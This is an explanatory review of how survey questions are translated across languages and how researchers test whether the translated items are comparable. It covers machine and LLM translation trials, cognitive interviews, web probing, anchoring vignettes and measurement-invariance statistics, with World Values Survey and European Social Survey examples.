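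| How the team made its second draft | Errors in German | Errors in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 36 | 44 |
| Machine translation, full post-editing | 43 | 37 |
| Machine translation, light post-editing | 79 | 41 |

Only the German team with light post-editing differed significantly from its control team, making 2.2 times as many errors. Zavala-Rojas and colleagues describe this as an expected increase of about two errors, but the figure in their model is a ratio. Most of the errors were of the mildest kind, which would not stop a respondent from understanding the question. One of the serious errors was using *ethnisch*, a word some Germans would find hard to understand, without explanation in an item about two people of different race or ethnic groups.

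The teams that used machine translation made different types of error from the control teams, which the totals do not show. The German control team made 1 error in the category for survey terminology and conventions, compared with 15 for each team that used machine translation. In Russian the figures were 4 for the control team, 11 with full post-editing and 9 with light. The teams that did full post-editing made fewer style errors in both languages. Machine translation systems are trained mostly on ordinary text, which may explain why they have trouble with the conventions of questionnaires.

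Zavala-Rojas and colleagues regard the results as encouraging, especially for full post-editing. But each method had only one team per language, so differences in errors could reflect how careful the teams were rather than which method they used. Having 268 segments does not solve this. The researchers suggest that the German team with light post-editing may have done worse because its review discussions were shorter. After two human translations and a review, the control teams' texts still had 36 errors in German and 44 in Russian. Proofreading and a pretest, which the experiment left out, might have caught some of them.

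In the experiment with 32 German versions, some translators also corrected a machine translation. The corrected versions gave results closer to those of the official German translation, and closer to one another, than the versions written from scratch. This may be because the machine draft was good, but people who correct the same draft also tend to produce similar texts. When translators missed a machine error, it biased the answers in the same direction in several versions. Two translators working independently can expose each other's mistakes, but this works less well if both start from the same machine translation.

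### Language models as reviewers and translators

Early work gave language models a more modest task. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 what would be difficult to translate in 282 survey questions, some of them from the WVS. Some prompts named no target language, and others specified Spanish for people in Spain or Mandarin for people in mainland China. The models listed sensitive topics, problems of formality, and concepts that differ between cultures or do not exist in the target culture. Such a list could help researchers write notes for translators. But the prompt asked for up to five difficulties, so the models had to look for problems whether or not a translator would have had trouble with them.

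By 2025 researchers were testing language models as translators. In *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using ChatGPT for Cross-cultural Survey Translation*, Sorato and Zavala-Rojas used GPT-4o mini, a small, inexpensive model, to translate 26 ESS and EVS items into German. They compared the output with a version made by two human translators and a reviewer. They tried five prompts with increasing guidance, at six settings for how much the model's output varies, and ran each combination five times. Adding four items from earlier surveys with their German translations to the prompt helped most. The variation setting made little difference.

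The model's translations were mostly close to the human ones, but it had trouble with some details that matter in a survey. It translated "extremely", at the end of an answer scale, as *extrem*, which in German often suggests something radical or excessive. The human translators used *äußerst*. The model also left out feminine forms of job titles and translated an occupational category as *Junior-Stufe/Mittelstufe nicht-manual*, which is very unnatural German. It sometimes translated the interviewer instruction "code all mentioned" as *Code alle genannten*, leaving "code" in English.

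The researchers' automatic measures also gave low similarity scores to good translations. For "neither agree nor disagree", the model often produced *weder noch*, while the human team had chosen a full sentence. The model's version scored low, although earlier ESS and EVS questionnaires had also used *weder noch*. A similarity score measures how close a translation is to one human version, which may not be the only good one.

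Five native German speakers who knew survey translation then compared the two versions of each item without being told which was which. They generally preferred the human version, but they chose it unanimously for only five of the 26 items and favoured the model's version for five others. Their agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.18, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas take the low agreement as a sign that the model's translations were mostly human-like, though they acknowledge that it may also reflect differences in the raters' tastes.

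German is a favourable case for machine translation because it is related to English and there is a great deal of German text to train on. Sorato and Zavala-Rojas cite a 2023 study in which Google Translate and GPT-3.5 translated a personality questionnaire into 33 languages. The machine translations were closest to the validated human ones in languages from the same family as English. A programme like the WVS, which covers many distant languages, can't assume that results for German will carry over. Newer models may well avoid the particular mistakes of GPT-4o mini, but people still need to check the translations in each language.

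### Agreement among translators

In all of these studies except the 32-version experiment, experts judged translations by reading them, either counting errors or choosing between versions. Like the translators, these experts know English, have seen the source question and know what it is supposed to measure. Respondents hear the question once, perhaps from an interviewer in a hurry, and have only the words in their own language to go by.

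A team can therefore agree on a translation that respondents understand differently from people in other countries. Any competent team would translate "corruption" into Korean as *pup'ae*, and back-translation would confirm the choice. If Szalay was right, Koreans and Americans would still have different objections to corruption in mind. Because the translators would have made no mistake, a reviewer or outside verifier would find nothing to correct.

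The pretest is the only step of the five that involves ordinary respondents, and the survey programmes do not always use it mainly to study comprehension. The ESS also uses its national pretests to check the length of the interview and whether the questionnaire sends people to the right next question. The EVS describes pretests in many countries but not all. When translators cannot decide between two wordings, the ESS may compare both in the pretest. But two wordings can produce similar answers for different reasons, so researchers have to ask people what they understood.

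## How do researchers find out what respondents understood?

Survey researchers commonly divide answering a question into four stages, and a translation can disturb any of them. *How Harmful are Survey Translations?* (Davidov and De Beuckelaer, 2010) summarises the model, which comes from Roger Tourangeau and others. Respondents work out what the question means (comprehension), bring relevant information to mind (recall), combine it into an opinion (judgement) and turn that opinion into one of the answers on offer (response).

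In English, the ESS trust item contrasts trusting most people with the view that "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". According to the Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines' *Appendix C (Examples of Common Causes of Mistranslation)*, one national version instead contrasted it with being mistrustful of "strangers". A respondent who hears "strangers" has understood a different question, and she may remember a swindler at the door and forget the neighbour who keeps her spare key. The English item also begins with "generally speaking", and if the translator leaves that out, she may judge by her latest experience rather than her experience as a whole. She then has to decide whether to give her real opinion and find the option closest to it, which may be worded more strongly or more mildly than in English.

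Davidov and De Beuckelaer expect language to matter most for sensitive items, where people care how their answers look. These items typically measure attitudes and values. The survey records only the chosen option, so a researcher who sees an odd national result can't tell which stage produced it.

### Cognitive interviews in seven countries

Cognitive interviewers use two main techniques. In thinking aloud, respondents say whatever goes through their minds while they answer. In probing, the interviewer follows the answer with questions such as "What does 'moral' mean to you here?" or "Why did you choose that number?" Probing is useful for catching people who answer without hesitation and report no problem because they don't realize they have misread the question.

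Cognitive interviews held in several countries must themselves be comparable. *Design and Analysis of Cognitive Interviews for Comparative Multinational Testing* (Miller, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2011) describes an attempt to achieve this. Teams in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Spain, Portugal, Bulgaria and Switzerland held 135 interviews in six languages, with at least ten in each country. They tested questions about taxes, the status of different age groups, and health. Each team translated a common interview guide by the TRAPD method, but interviewers could depart from it to follow up on anything unexpected.

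The researchers analyzed the interviews at three levels. During each interview, the interviewer tried to establish how the respondent had arrived at an answer. Each team then looked for patterns across its interviews. Finally, everyone met in Washington with their notes charted in English and asked whether a pattern was specific to one country and, if so, why.

The researchers sorted the problems by cause, because the remedy depends on the cause. Some problems lay in the English question. For example, respondents everywhere struggled to generalise about a whole age group, which is a flaw but probably doesn't distort comparisons. Others were translation errors, such as a Portuguese question on the income tax authorities that didn't mention income tax. A third kind arose because the English was hard to translate. One item asked how likely it was that people under 30 would be described as "moral",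 a word whose direct translations were not in everyday use. Respondents in other countries took it to mean knowing right from wrong, but those in Germany did not, and the group decided against using the word. The last kind came from respondents' circumstances rather than the wording. Some Swiss respondents felt they knew too little to choose between three tax systems, and the Swiss researcher suggested that this was because the head of the household alone handles the tax return.

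Miller and colleagues also report that earlier ESS work found differences in how people understood the word "democracy". People in the new democracies of East and Central Europe tended to think of free elections, while people in older democracies tended to think of civil rights and liberties. If a government holds fair elections but harasses journalists, a respondent thinking of elections could call the country democratic and one thinking of civil rights could disagree, even though they agree on all the facts.

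The method's weaknesses are hard to separate from its findings. The interviewers in Bulgaria, Portugal and Switzerland were new to cognitive interviewing, and inexperienced interviewers who probe less tend to find fewer problems. For each national difference, the group had to ask whether it came from the respondents, the interviewing style or the level of detail in the notes. The notes also had to be translated into English before everyone could read them, so the evidence about what a German meant by "moral" depended on a translation.

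People's accounts of their own reasoning are also not fully reliable. Miller and colleagues asked 68 respondents to rate their pain over the past week in two different ways, one right after the other, and 19 gave inconsistent answers. Two of them first reported no pain because a pill had relieved it, then moments later rated the pain as it had been before the pill. Both explanations make sense, but neither respondent was reporting a settled opinion. If people work out an answer afresh each time, they may also work out their account of how they reached it only when the interviewer asks.

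### Web probing and civil disobedience

Ten interviews can reveal an unexpected reading but not how common it is. If one person in twenty understands a word differently, ten interviews have a 60% chance of missing that reading. Web probing addresses this by asking hundreds of people an open-ended follow-up question in an online survey.

In *Item comparability in cross-national surveys*, Behr, Braun and colleagues (2014) used this method to study an item on civil disobedience from the International Social Survey Programme, which repeats shared questions in dozens of countries. Respondents rate six democratic rights from 1 ("not at all important") to 7 ("very important"), and the last is that "citizens may engage in acts of civil disobedience when they oppose government action". In 2004 the average for the other five rights was between 6.2 and 6.6 in all the countries studied. The average for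 civil disobedience was 3.8 to 4.1 in Canada, Denmark and the United States, and 5.0 to 5.5 in Germany, Hungary and Spain.

In January 2011 the researchers repeated the questions online with 3,695 people in these six countries, and the countries fell into the same two groups. They then randomly assigned each respondent to one of two follow-up questions, or probes. One asked what ideas the person associated with the phrase "civil disobedience" and requested examples. The other asked why the person had chosen the number they gave as their answer.

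To count these answers, the researchers first had the Danish, Hungarian and Spanish ones translated into German. They then drew up categories such as violence or destruction, peaceful action and breaking the law, and assigned each answer to every category that fitted. In a check on a tenth of the answers, coders agreed in 79% to 88% of cases on the first probe, depending on the country. The researchers could then compare percentages across countries to examine the suspicion that "civil disobedience" sounds more violent in some places. For example, 60 of 241 Canadians (24.9%) had named violence or destruction.

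| | Average support (1–7) | Associated the phrase with violence or destruction | Explained their rating by politicians ignoring the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 4.3 | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| United States | 4.5 | 21.4% | 4.2% |
| Denmark | 4.5 | 7.0% | 6.5% |
| Spain | 5.2 | 7.7% | 11.6% |
| Western Germany | 5.5 | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| Eastern Germany | 5.5 | 5.4% | 18.0% |
| Hungary | 5.9 | 2.5% | 14.8% |

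The violent reading can't fully explain low support for civil disobedience, because Danes supported it as little as Americans did but seldom mentioned violence. Behr and colleagues suggest that the reason in Denmark was that people were more satisfied with their politicians than the Germans, Hungarians and Spaniards were.

The researchers also estimated how much the differences in meaning mattered. People who mentioned violence rated civil disobedience about 1.5 points lower than others did. Hungarians rated it 1.32 points higher than Americans, and the gap was 1.12 points among people with the same associations. The reasons people gave for their ratings explained more of the gap. In the half of the sample that received the second probe, accounting for those reasons reduced the gap from 1.49 to 1.06 points. Behr and colleagues recommend that future surveys specify what form of civil disobedience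 they mean.

The division between meaning and attitude is only approximate. Someone who dislikes protest may think of violent examples because of that dislike, so the association would reflect their attitude and not a separate difference in meaning. Each respondent saw only one probe, so the study can't show how far the two explanations overlap. About 23% of respondents gave no usable answer to the question about associations, and the online panels were not random samples of the population. Unlike an interviewer, a web survey also can't follow up on unclear answers. Few respondents copied a definition from the internet (24 of more than 1,800).

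Probing doesn't always reveal a large difference. In *Using Web Probing to Elucidate Respondents' Understanding of 'Minorities'*, Braun, Behr and colleagues (2019) asked people in Germany, Britain, the United States, Mexico and Spain which groups they had in mind when they rated the importance of protecting minorities' rights. The groups differed only slightly between countries. Meitinger, Braun and Behr (2018) recommend web probing for finding out why a question isn't comparable, which statistical tests on the answers alone don't explain.

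### Response styles and answer labels

Two people can understand a question identically and hold the same opinion but choose different answers because they have different response styles. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, mention acquiescence (agreeing readily) and extreme responding (preferring the ends of the scale). Extreme responding may greatly increase the share of a country's respondents who "strongly agree" without changing the country's average, so how much it matters depends on which figure a newspaper prints. Acquiescence is easier to spot if a questionnaire includes opposing statements, because some people will then agree with both.

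People may also apply different standards when they answer the same question. King and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who points out that Kerala has the highest literacy and longevity of any Indian state but also, by a wide margin, the highest rate of self-reported illness. Bihar, with poor medical care and low longevity, has one of the lowest rates. Self-reported rates of the same illnesses are even higher in the United States than in Kerala. Ranking populations by their self-reported health would therefore nearly reverse their actual order.

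Translated answer labels may not match the originals. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines warn against turning a scale from "bad" to "good" into one from "not good" to "good", since "not good" is milder than "bad". They also note that some languages have no natural phrase for "not at all often", so translators use "never". Krajčeva and Dept (2022), in *Anticipating Culture-Driven Perception Shifts in 3MC Surveys*, give an Arabic example from their work at cApStAn, the company that checks ESS translations. The English options were "often or very often", "sometimes" and "never or almost never". Arabic has no way to render "very often", and "almost never" is difficult, so they suggested "often or frequently" and "seldom or never". Someone who does something twice a year might choose "sometimes" in English, because twice a year is more than almost never, but could reasonably choose "seldom or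 never" in Arabic.

### Anchoring vignettes

King and colleagues proposed measuring differences in how people use a scale and then correcting for them. Respondents rate themselves and several imaginary people on the same scale. The imaginary people are the same for everyone, so if respondents in two countries rate them differently, the researchers attribute the difference to how people use the scale.

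One example is a question about political efficacy, the sense of having a say in government. Each vignette, or short description, is about someone without clean drinking water. Moses can't vote, feels that nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence. Jane could vote for an opposition party that promises to help, but thinks it's futile because the government is certain to win. Alison supports an opposition candidate who has promised to act and looks set to win. Respondents rate how much say each person has in getting the government to address issues that interest that person, from 1 ("no say at all") to 5 ("unlimited say"), and answer the same question about themselves.

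Suppose that two respondents in different countries give these invented answers:

| | First respondent | Second respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Own say in government | 3 | 4 |
| Moses | 1 | 3 |
| Jane | 2 | 4 |
| Alison | 4 | 5 |
| Position relative to the vignettes (1–7) | 5 | 4 |

The second respondent rates her own say at 4 and the first rates his at 3, so the raw answers put her ahead. But she gives even Moses a 3, and her 4 puts her level with Jane, who thinks voting is futile. The first respondent's 3 puts him above Jane and below Alison. Three vignettes create seven possible positions: below Moses (1), level with him (2), between Moses and Jane (3), level with Jane (4), between Jane and Alison (5), level with Alison (6) and above her (7). The first respondent moves to 5 and the second to 4, which reverses their order. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* applies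 the same recoding to personality questionnaires. Some respondents, however, give two characters the same rating or put them in the wrong order. If the second respondent had given both Moses and Jane a 4, any position from 2 to 4 would fit her answers.

The correction handles both response styles and mismatched labels, because people rate the characters with the same habits and labels they use for themselves. It doesn't fix differences in how people understand a term like "civil disobedience", because it adjusts only for how they use the answer options. The vignettes also have to be translated, and a version in which Moses sounds angry instead of resigned would introduce a new error.

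### Whether the two assumptions hold

The vignette method depends on two assumptions. Response consistency means that people use the scale in the same way for themselves and for the characters. It fails if, for example, people who feel inferior to the characters require more influence of themselves than of the characters before choosing "a lot of say". Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level of the construct in any given character, apart from random error. It fails if some readers think a vignette is about influence through elections and others think it is about influence through personal connections.

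Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested both assumptions behind anchoring vignettes with people aged 50 and over at eight sites in Africa and Asia. Roughly 9,000 people rated characters who had different degrees of difficulty moving around, and a similar number rated characters who had difficulty with memory and learning. Vignette equivalence held within the sites in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India but not within those in Tanzania, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam. It also failed across countries.

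To test response consistency, the researchers used outside evidence about the respondents, such as how fast they walked four metres and how many words they could recall. From these measurements they worked out where each group drew the line between, say, mild and moderate difficulty for themselves, and compared it with the line they drew for the characters in the vignettes. They could do this at only three sites, with a few hundred people, and the lines did not match across countries. They concluded that vignettes could not be used to correct the comparison between countries.

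Results for politics in Europe are more encouraging. Lin and Lee (2023), in *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, asked about 2,000 people in each of nine countries to place three imaginary parties, and then themselves, on an eleven-point scale from left to right. Differences between countries in how people used the scale were fairly small, at least within Western Europe, and clearly smaller than those King and colleagues found for political efficacy. But the party descriptions showed what left and right meant by giving each party's position on economic regulation, redistribution, the size of government and cultural diversity. In an ordinary survey, which doesn't include these descriptions, people in different countries could still mean different things by "left".

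Better vignettes may not solve the problem, because the assumptions partly conflict. A detailed description helps everyone picture the same person, but it also makes that person less like the reader, who may then judge the character by a different standard. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* describes this difficulty in research on patients' quality of life. Vignettes also make a survey considerably longer. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tried replacing some of the text with pictures in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*.

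Researchers can check what someone says about her mobility by timing her as she walks four metres, but they have no similar test of how much a value such as loyalty matters to her. They therefore largely have to assume that she judges her own loyalty the same way she judges a character's.

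## What can statistical tests show about comparability?

Unlike interviews, web probes and vignettes, statistical tests of comparability don't require asking respondents anything extra. They use the answers a survey has already collected, provided it has several items on the same construct. If people in one country trust public institutions more than people in another, they should give higher answers to every item about that trust. When three such items show no gap between the countries and a fourth shows a large one, the fourth probably works differently in one country than in the other.

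### The factor model

Most of these tests start from a factor model, which breaks each answer into parts. The intercept is the average answer of people at the zero point of the construct, and it is high for statements that nearly everyone can agree with. The model then adds the person's latent value, meaning her unobserved position on the construct, multiplied by the item's loading. The loading is the number of points by which the answer rises when the latent value rises by one unit. Anything else that affects the answer, such as a passing mood, counts as error and averages out to zero across many people. In symbols:

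X = τ + λθ + ε

X is the answer, τ (tau) the intercept, λ (lambda) the loading, θ (theta) the latent value and ε (epsilon) the error. Suppose an item asks people to rate their trust in the courts from 0 to 10, with an intercept of 6 and a loading of 1.5. Someone at the zero point of latent trust will answer 6 on average, and someone one unit above it will answer 7.5. The zero point is arbitrary, and researchers often set it at one country's average.

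A translation can change an item's intercept and its loading. A milder phrase is easier to agree with, so the intercept goes up. A phrase only loosely connected with the construct has a lower loading, because people with high and low latent values answer it in much the same way. Researchers therefore start by giving each country its own intercept and loading, then check whether the countries could share them.

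### Three levels of invariance

Statistical tests check comparability in steps, from the least demanding condition to the most demanding. *Bringing Values Back In* (Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz, 2008) sets out these steps and applies them to the European Social Survey.

Configural invariance means that the same items measure the same construct in every country, although the loadings may differ in size. If it fails, a total score combines different things in different countries, so the scores can't be compared. If it holds but stronger forms of invariance don't, researchers know that the construct has the same general structure everywhere but still can't compare scores on it.

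Metric invariance means the loadings are also equal. A one-unit rise in trust then raises the answers by the same amount in every country, so researchers can compare relationships, such as whether trust rises more steeply with education in Denmark than in Spain. Van de Vijver's comparison of Celsius with kelvin illustrates this case.

Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Only then do the averages of two countries become comparable, for a reason that follows from the formula. Let M be the average answer in a country and μ (mu) the average latent value. Errors average out to zero, so M₁ = τ₁ + λ₁μ₁ in Country 1 and M₂ = τ₂ + λ₂μ₂ in Country 2. If the loadings are equal, subtracting one from the other gives:

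M₁ − M₂ = λ(μ₁ − μ₂) + (τ₁ − τ₂)

When an item has the same loading in two language groups, the gap between their average answers is the loading times the real difference in values, plus the difference in intercepts. A survey measures only the total gap. If the intercepts are also equal, the whole gap comes from values. If the loadings differ, the gap also includes (λ₁ − λ₂)μ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ are the two groups' loadings and μ₂ is the second group's average on the value. The distortion then depends on how strongly people hold the value, so no fixed correction can remove it.

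### One mistranslated item in a scale of four

In a hypothetical example, people in Country 1 and Country 2 trust public institutions equally. Surveys in both countries ask about trust in the courts, the police, parliament and the civil service on a scale from 0 to 10, and each item has a loading of 1.5. In Country 2, the translator used a phrase for "the civil service" that most people take to mean public services such as schools and hospitals. These are more popular than officials, so that item's intercept is 1.2 points higher than in Country 1.

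| Item | Average in Country 1 | Average in Country 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Police | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| Parliament | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Civil service | 5.0 | 6.2 | 1.2 |
| All four items | 5.5 | 5.8 | 0.3 |

A researcher who averages the four items will report that Country 2 is more trusting by 0.3 points, even though the whole gap comes from the translation.

A test of scalar invariance would detect this problem. The test assumes equal intercepts, so only a real difference in trust could produce gaps, and because the loadings are equal, all four gaps would have to be the same size. The best-fitting gap is about 0.3, which is 0.3 too high for the courts, the police and parliament and 0.9 too low for the civil service, so the model fits badly. If the researcher lets the civil service item have a different intercept in Country 2, the model fits and the estimated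 difference in trust drops to zero.

Now suppose the survey asked only about the civil service. The researcher sees one gap of 1.2 points and has to divide it between a difference in trust, multiplied by 1.5, and a difference in intercepts. Country 2 could be 0.8 units more trusting, with a perfect translation; no more trusting, with a translation that adds 1.2 points; or 0.4 units more trusting, with a translation that adds 0.6 points. All three explanations fit the data perfectly, so no statistical test can distinguish them.

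Even the four-item case depends on the assumption that most of the items are sound. The figures in the table would be the same if people in Country 2 really were 0.8 units more trusting and the translations of the other three items had each lowered the answers by 1.2 points. Researchers prefer the explanation with one faulty item because it is simpler, which is usually sensible.

### How researchers run the test

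Researchers fit the factor model to all the countries at once, a method called multiple-group confirmatory factor analysis. They begin with the configural model, then force the loadings to be equal, then the intercepts. The models are nested, meaning that each one adds restrictions to the previous one. A restriction can never improve the fit, so researchers check how much worse the fit becomes.

Researchers have traditionally used a chi-square test to check whether the model's fit worsens by more than chance would produce. With tens of thousands of respondents, however, the test detects differences too small to matter, so researchers rely more on fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits the data than one in which the items are unrelated, and 1 is a perfect score. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures how far the model is from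 the data, allowing for the model's complexity, and 0 is perfect. Many researchers accept a model with a CFI above 0.90 or 0.95 and an RMSEA below 0.05.

The usual rule for the steps between levels comes from a 2007 paper by Fang Fang Chen. A level fails if the CFI drops by more than 0.01 and the RMSEA rises by more than 0.015. Chen derived these cutoffs from simulations with two groups. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, a guide to these methods for political scientists, notes that they may be too strict for surveys of many countries. It cites a proposal by Rutkowski and Svetina to allow a CFI drop of up to 0.02 and an RMSEA rise of up to 0.03 when testing loadings across more than ten groups.

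Fit indices are not fully dependable. In a simulation by Chen and others, the 0.05 limit for RMSEA almost never rejected even badly wrong models once samples reached 800 people, and most national samples are larger than that. With a three-item scale, the configural model always fits perfectly, whether or not the items belong together, because its three loadings can exactly reproduce the only three correlations among the items.

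### Relaxing exact equality

Scalar invariance often fails, especially when there are many countries, and statisticians have developed several ways of comparing averages without it.

Under partial invariance, researchers let the loadings or intercepts of the worst items differ between countries, as in the civil service example, and compare countries using the rest. One common rule requires at least two items per construct to have equal loadings and intercepts, and another requires this of at least half the items. Both rules require two items on a four-item scale, but on a ten-item scale the second requires five. Some simulations suggest that partial invariance isn't always enough for a sound comparison.

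The approximate Bayesian method allows every item to differ a little between countries. The researcher assumes in advance that the differences are probably close to zero, rather than exactly zero as in the exact test, and expresses this as a distribution with a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, 95% of the differences should lie within about 0.2 of zero, and with 0.05, within about 0.44. The method works best when countries differ in many small ways that cancel out. A few countries with large differences can bias the results. Statisticians at first considered a variance of 0.05 harmless, but later simulations suggest that ranking countries may require a variance of 0.005 to 0.01.

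Alignment begins with the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. An algorithm then looks for the country averages that make the loadings and intercepts as similar as possible across countries, favouring a few large differences over many medium-sized ones. In the four-item example, it should find equal trust and one large shift in the civil service item. Published rules allow 20%, 25% or 29% of the loadings and intercepts to differ. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) applies the method to a scale of trust in scientists.

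Alignment can produce comparable averages where the other methods fail, as *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* illustrates with the WVS. In the sixth wave, 89,565 people in 60 countries rated how essential each item on a list was to democracy. Three items formed a liberal scale: free elections, civil rights that protect people from the state, and equal rights for women. Neither exact nor partial scalar invariance held across countries. The Bayesian model fit best with a variance of 0.1, which allows differences of about 0.6. Under alignment, between 37% and 55% of countries had a clearly different intercept, depending on the item, well above the tolerated share.

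The article nevertheless accepts the aligned averages because of a simulation. The simulation generated artificial answers, using the estimated loadings, intercepts and averages as the true values, and ran the alignment again. The recovered country averages correlated with the true ones at more than 0.98. This shows that the method can find the averages in data that resemble the model, but not that the original estimates were right, because any shift that alignment had mistaken for a real difference would have become part of the simulated truth. The aligned averages correlated strongly with the simple ones, but some countries' ranks differed noticeably between the two.

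### Testing one item at a time

Educational testers developed a related approach, differential item functioning, to find exam questions that are unfair to one group. They compare how people with the same overall ability answer a question. If boys and girls of equal ability have different chances of getting it right, the question functions differently for the two groups. For an attitude scale, researchers match people on the construct instead. A difference between groups that is constant at every level of the construct corresponds to unequal intercepts, and one that changes with the level corresponds to unequal loadings.

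One small example is a survey by the dating platform Fledge.Love, which asked its users in late 2025 about AI agents that could chat with potential partners for them. Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues (2026) published the 2,617 responses in *Two-sided receptivity to conversational AI agents in online dating*. Of these, 232 were in English and the rest in Russian. Four of the seven items asked about having their own agent, and three about encountering someone else's.

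For each item, the researchers compared a model in which it worked the same way in both languages with a model in which the English version could differ. No item about one's own agent showed a difference, but two others did. One asked how people would react if somebody else's agent replied to them. Its test statistic was 15.4, a value that would occur by chance about once in a thousand times. The other asked about two agents talking to each other before their owners met. Its statistic was 41.3, which is far less likely to occur by chance. Leshchikova and colleagues advise using only the other five items to compare the languages, or letting these two differ in the model.

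The Russian wording may help explain the second result. The option "Funny, I would watch their conversation" uses a masculine verb, while a similar option in the item on group chats gives both the masculine and the feminine form. The item with the masculine verb was the only one that worked differently for men and women. The masculine form may have put some women off, but the test can't confirm this.

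The test also did not flag an item that clearly differed between the two forms. For the question on group chats, the Russian form included the answer "strange and frightening", which the English form lacked. The researchers coded this answer the same as "doubtful", the most negative English option, so the extra choice may not have affected the coded answers. With only 232 English forms, the test could also have missed a real effect. The app's language determined which form a person received, so even the two flagged items could reflect who uses the app in English rather than how the items were translated.

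### Results for value scales

The ESS values scale describes 21 people in a sentence or two each, such as someone who likes to think up new ideas and do things in an original way. Respondents say how much each person is like them, with six options from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The items measure ten basic values from a theory by Shalom Schwartz, including security, achievement and benevolence. Davidov and colleagues tested the scale with 39,596 people in 20 countries from the survey's first round, in 2002–3.

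Researchers who tested a model of ten values in 20 countries could not separate all ten statistically, so they merged three pairs that lie close together in the theory, such as power and achievement. They also let four items relate to a second value, after seeing where the original model fitted poorly. The resulting configural model had a CFI of 0.91, which did not change when they made the loadings equal across countries but fell to 0.82 when they made the intercepts equal. They concluded that the countries could be compared on how values relate to other attitudes, but not on the average importance of the values.

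The conclusion depended on the fit index. RMSEA rose only from 0.01 to 0.02, so a researcher who checked only RMSEA would have accepted equal intercepts. Under Chen's rule of checking for a change in both indices, the case might be borderline despite the large fall in CFI.

Models fit better for smaller groups of countries. For Denmark and Spain, Davidov and colleagues got an acceptable fit after freeing the intercepts of five items. Spaniards gave more importance than Danes to security (by 0.91 points) and to power and achievement (by 0.42), while Danes gave more importance to hedonism (by 0.40). The security difference is the largest, but it rests on only two items, whose intercepts the model treats as equal across the two countries. If translation had shifted answers to both items in the same direction, the test would not have detected it.

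In *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, Alemán and Woods (2016) tested the scales behind Inglehart and Welzel's map of world cultures, using WVS data from 1981 to 2014. They found that the scales were mostly not comparable across countries, except among a few wealthy Western societies. Their test covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, and three of those zones were represented by one country each.

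In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) extended the test to all ten zones. Welzel's index measures how far people want freedom and equal rights for themselves and others. It combines twelve items in four groups: independence as a quality in children, gender equality, people's say in public decisions, and acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality. In the sixth wave (2010–2014), the index did not even reach configural invariance. Every zone had at least one item with a very low loading, and some loadings were negative. Sokolov had to drop two items in some zones before the software could find a solution: whether men should have priority when jobs are scarce (three zones) and protecting freedom of speech (five zones).

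The method may be part of the problem. Respondents answer the items on children's qualities and on how much say people should have by choosing or ranking priorities, and standard factor models do not suit such answers. But the gender equality items, which are ordinary agree–disagree statements, also failed the tests. Welzel and Inglehart reply that their index does not need to pass such tests.

Only the three items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality came close to working everywhere. The supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* reports their CFI across the ten zones as 1.000 for the configural model, 0.911 with equal loadings and 0.557 with equal intercepts. The perfect first value is uninformative because there are only three items, but CFI then falls by many times the usual limit. Yet the same items passed the approximate Bayesian test of comparability with a variance of 0.01.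 That result depended on which item the researcher picked as the reference for the others. When Sokolov picked homosexuality, the model fitted only if he raised the variance to 0.05.

He then used the variance of 0.05 to compare individual countries in each of the first six waves. The items passed in waves 1, 2, 3 and 5, but in wave 4 they passed only after he removed Algeria, Bangladesh, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The fit measures disagreed for wave 6. If the later simulations are right that rankings need a variance of 0.01 or less, these country results are weaker evidence than they seemed in 2018. The adjustment changed countries' positions more in wave 4, where the simple and adjusted averages correlated at 0.82, than in waves 3, 5 and 6, where they correlated at 0.91 to 0.94.

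In the countries that fitted worst, acceptance of homosexuality was only weakly related to acceptance of divorce and abortion. Sokolov attributes this to religion, since Islamic law treats homosexual acts as a crime but permits divorce and abortion in some circumstances. People who privately accept all three might also be afraid to say that they accept homosexuality. Sokolov therefore interprets the failed test as a real difference in how people connect these issues, not a translation error. The test statistics alone could not have shown whether the cause was this difference or a badly translated word.

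Psychologists have had similar difficulties with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of such instruments, reports that the five-part model failed in a study of 27 countries, conducted in their official languages, and that invariance did not hold between Iran and the United States. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, a study of Dutch translations, reports that in most of the 27 countries the five values overlapped too much to be separate. Scores on the Dutch version could not be compared even between men and women.

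A second version of the questionnaire, published in 2023, splits fairness into equality and proportionality. Its developers tried it in 19 countries. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* reports a recent test of it that compared male and female trainee teachers in Ghana. The CFI was 0.967 for the configural model, 0.961 with equal loadings and 0.960 with equal intercepts, well within the limits. The questionnaire can therefore be used to compare Ghanaian men and women, but this result doesn't show whether a French or Japanese version matches the English.

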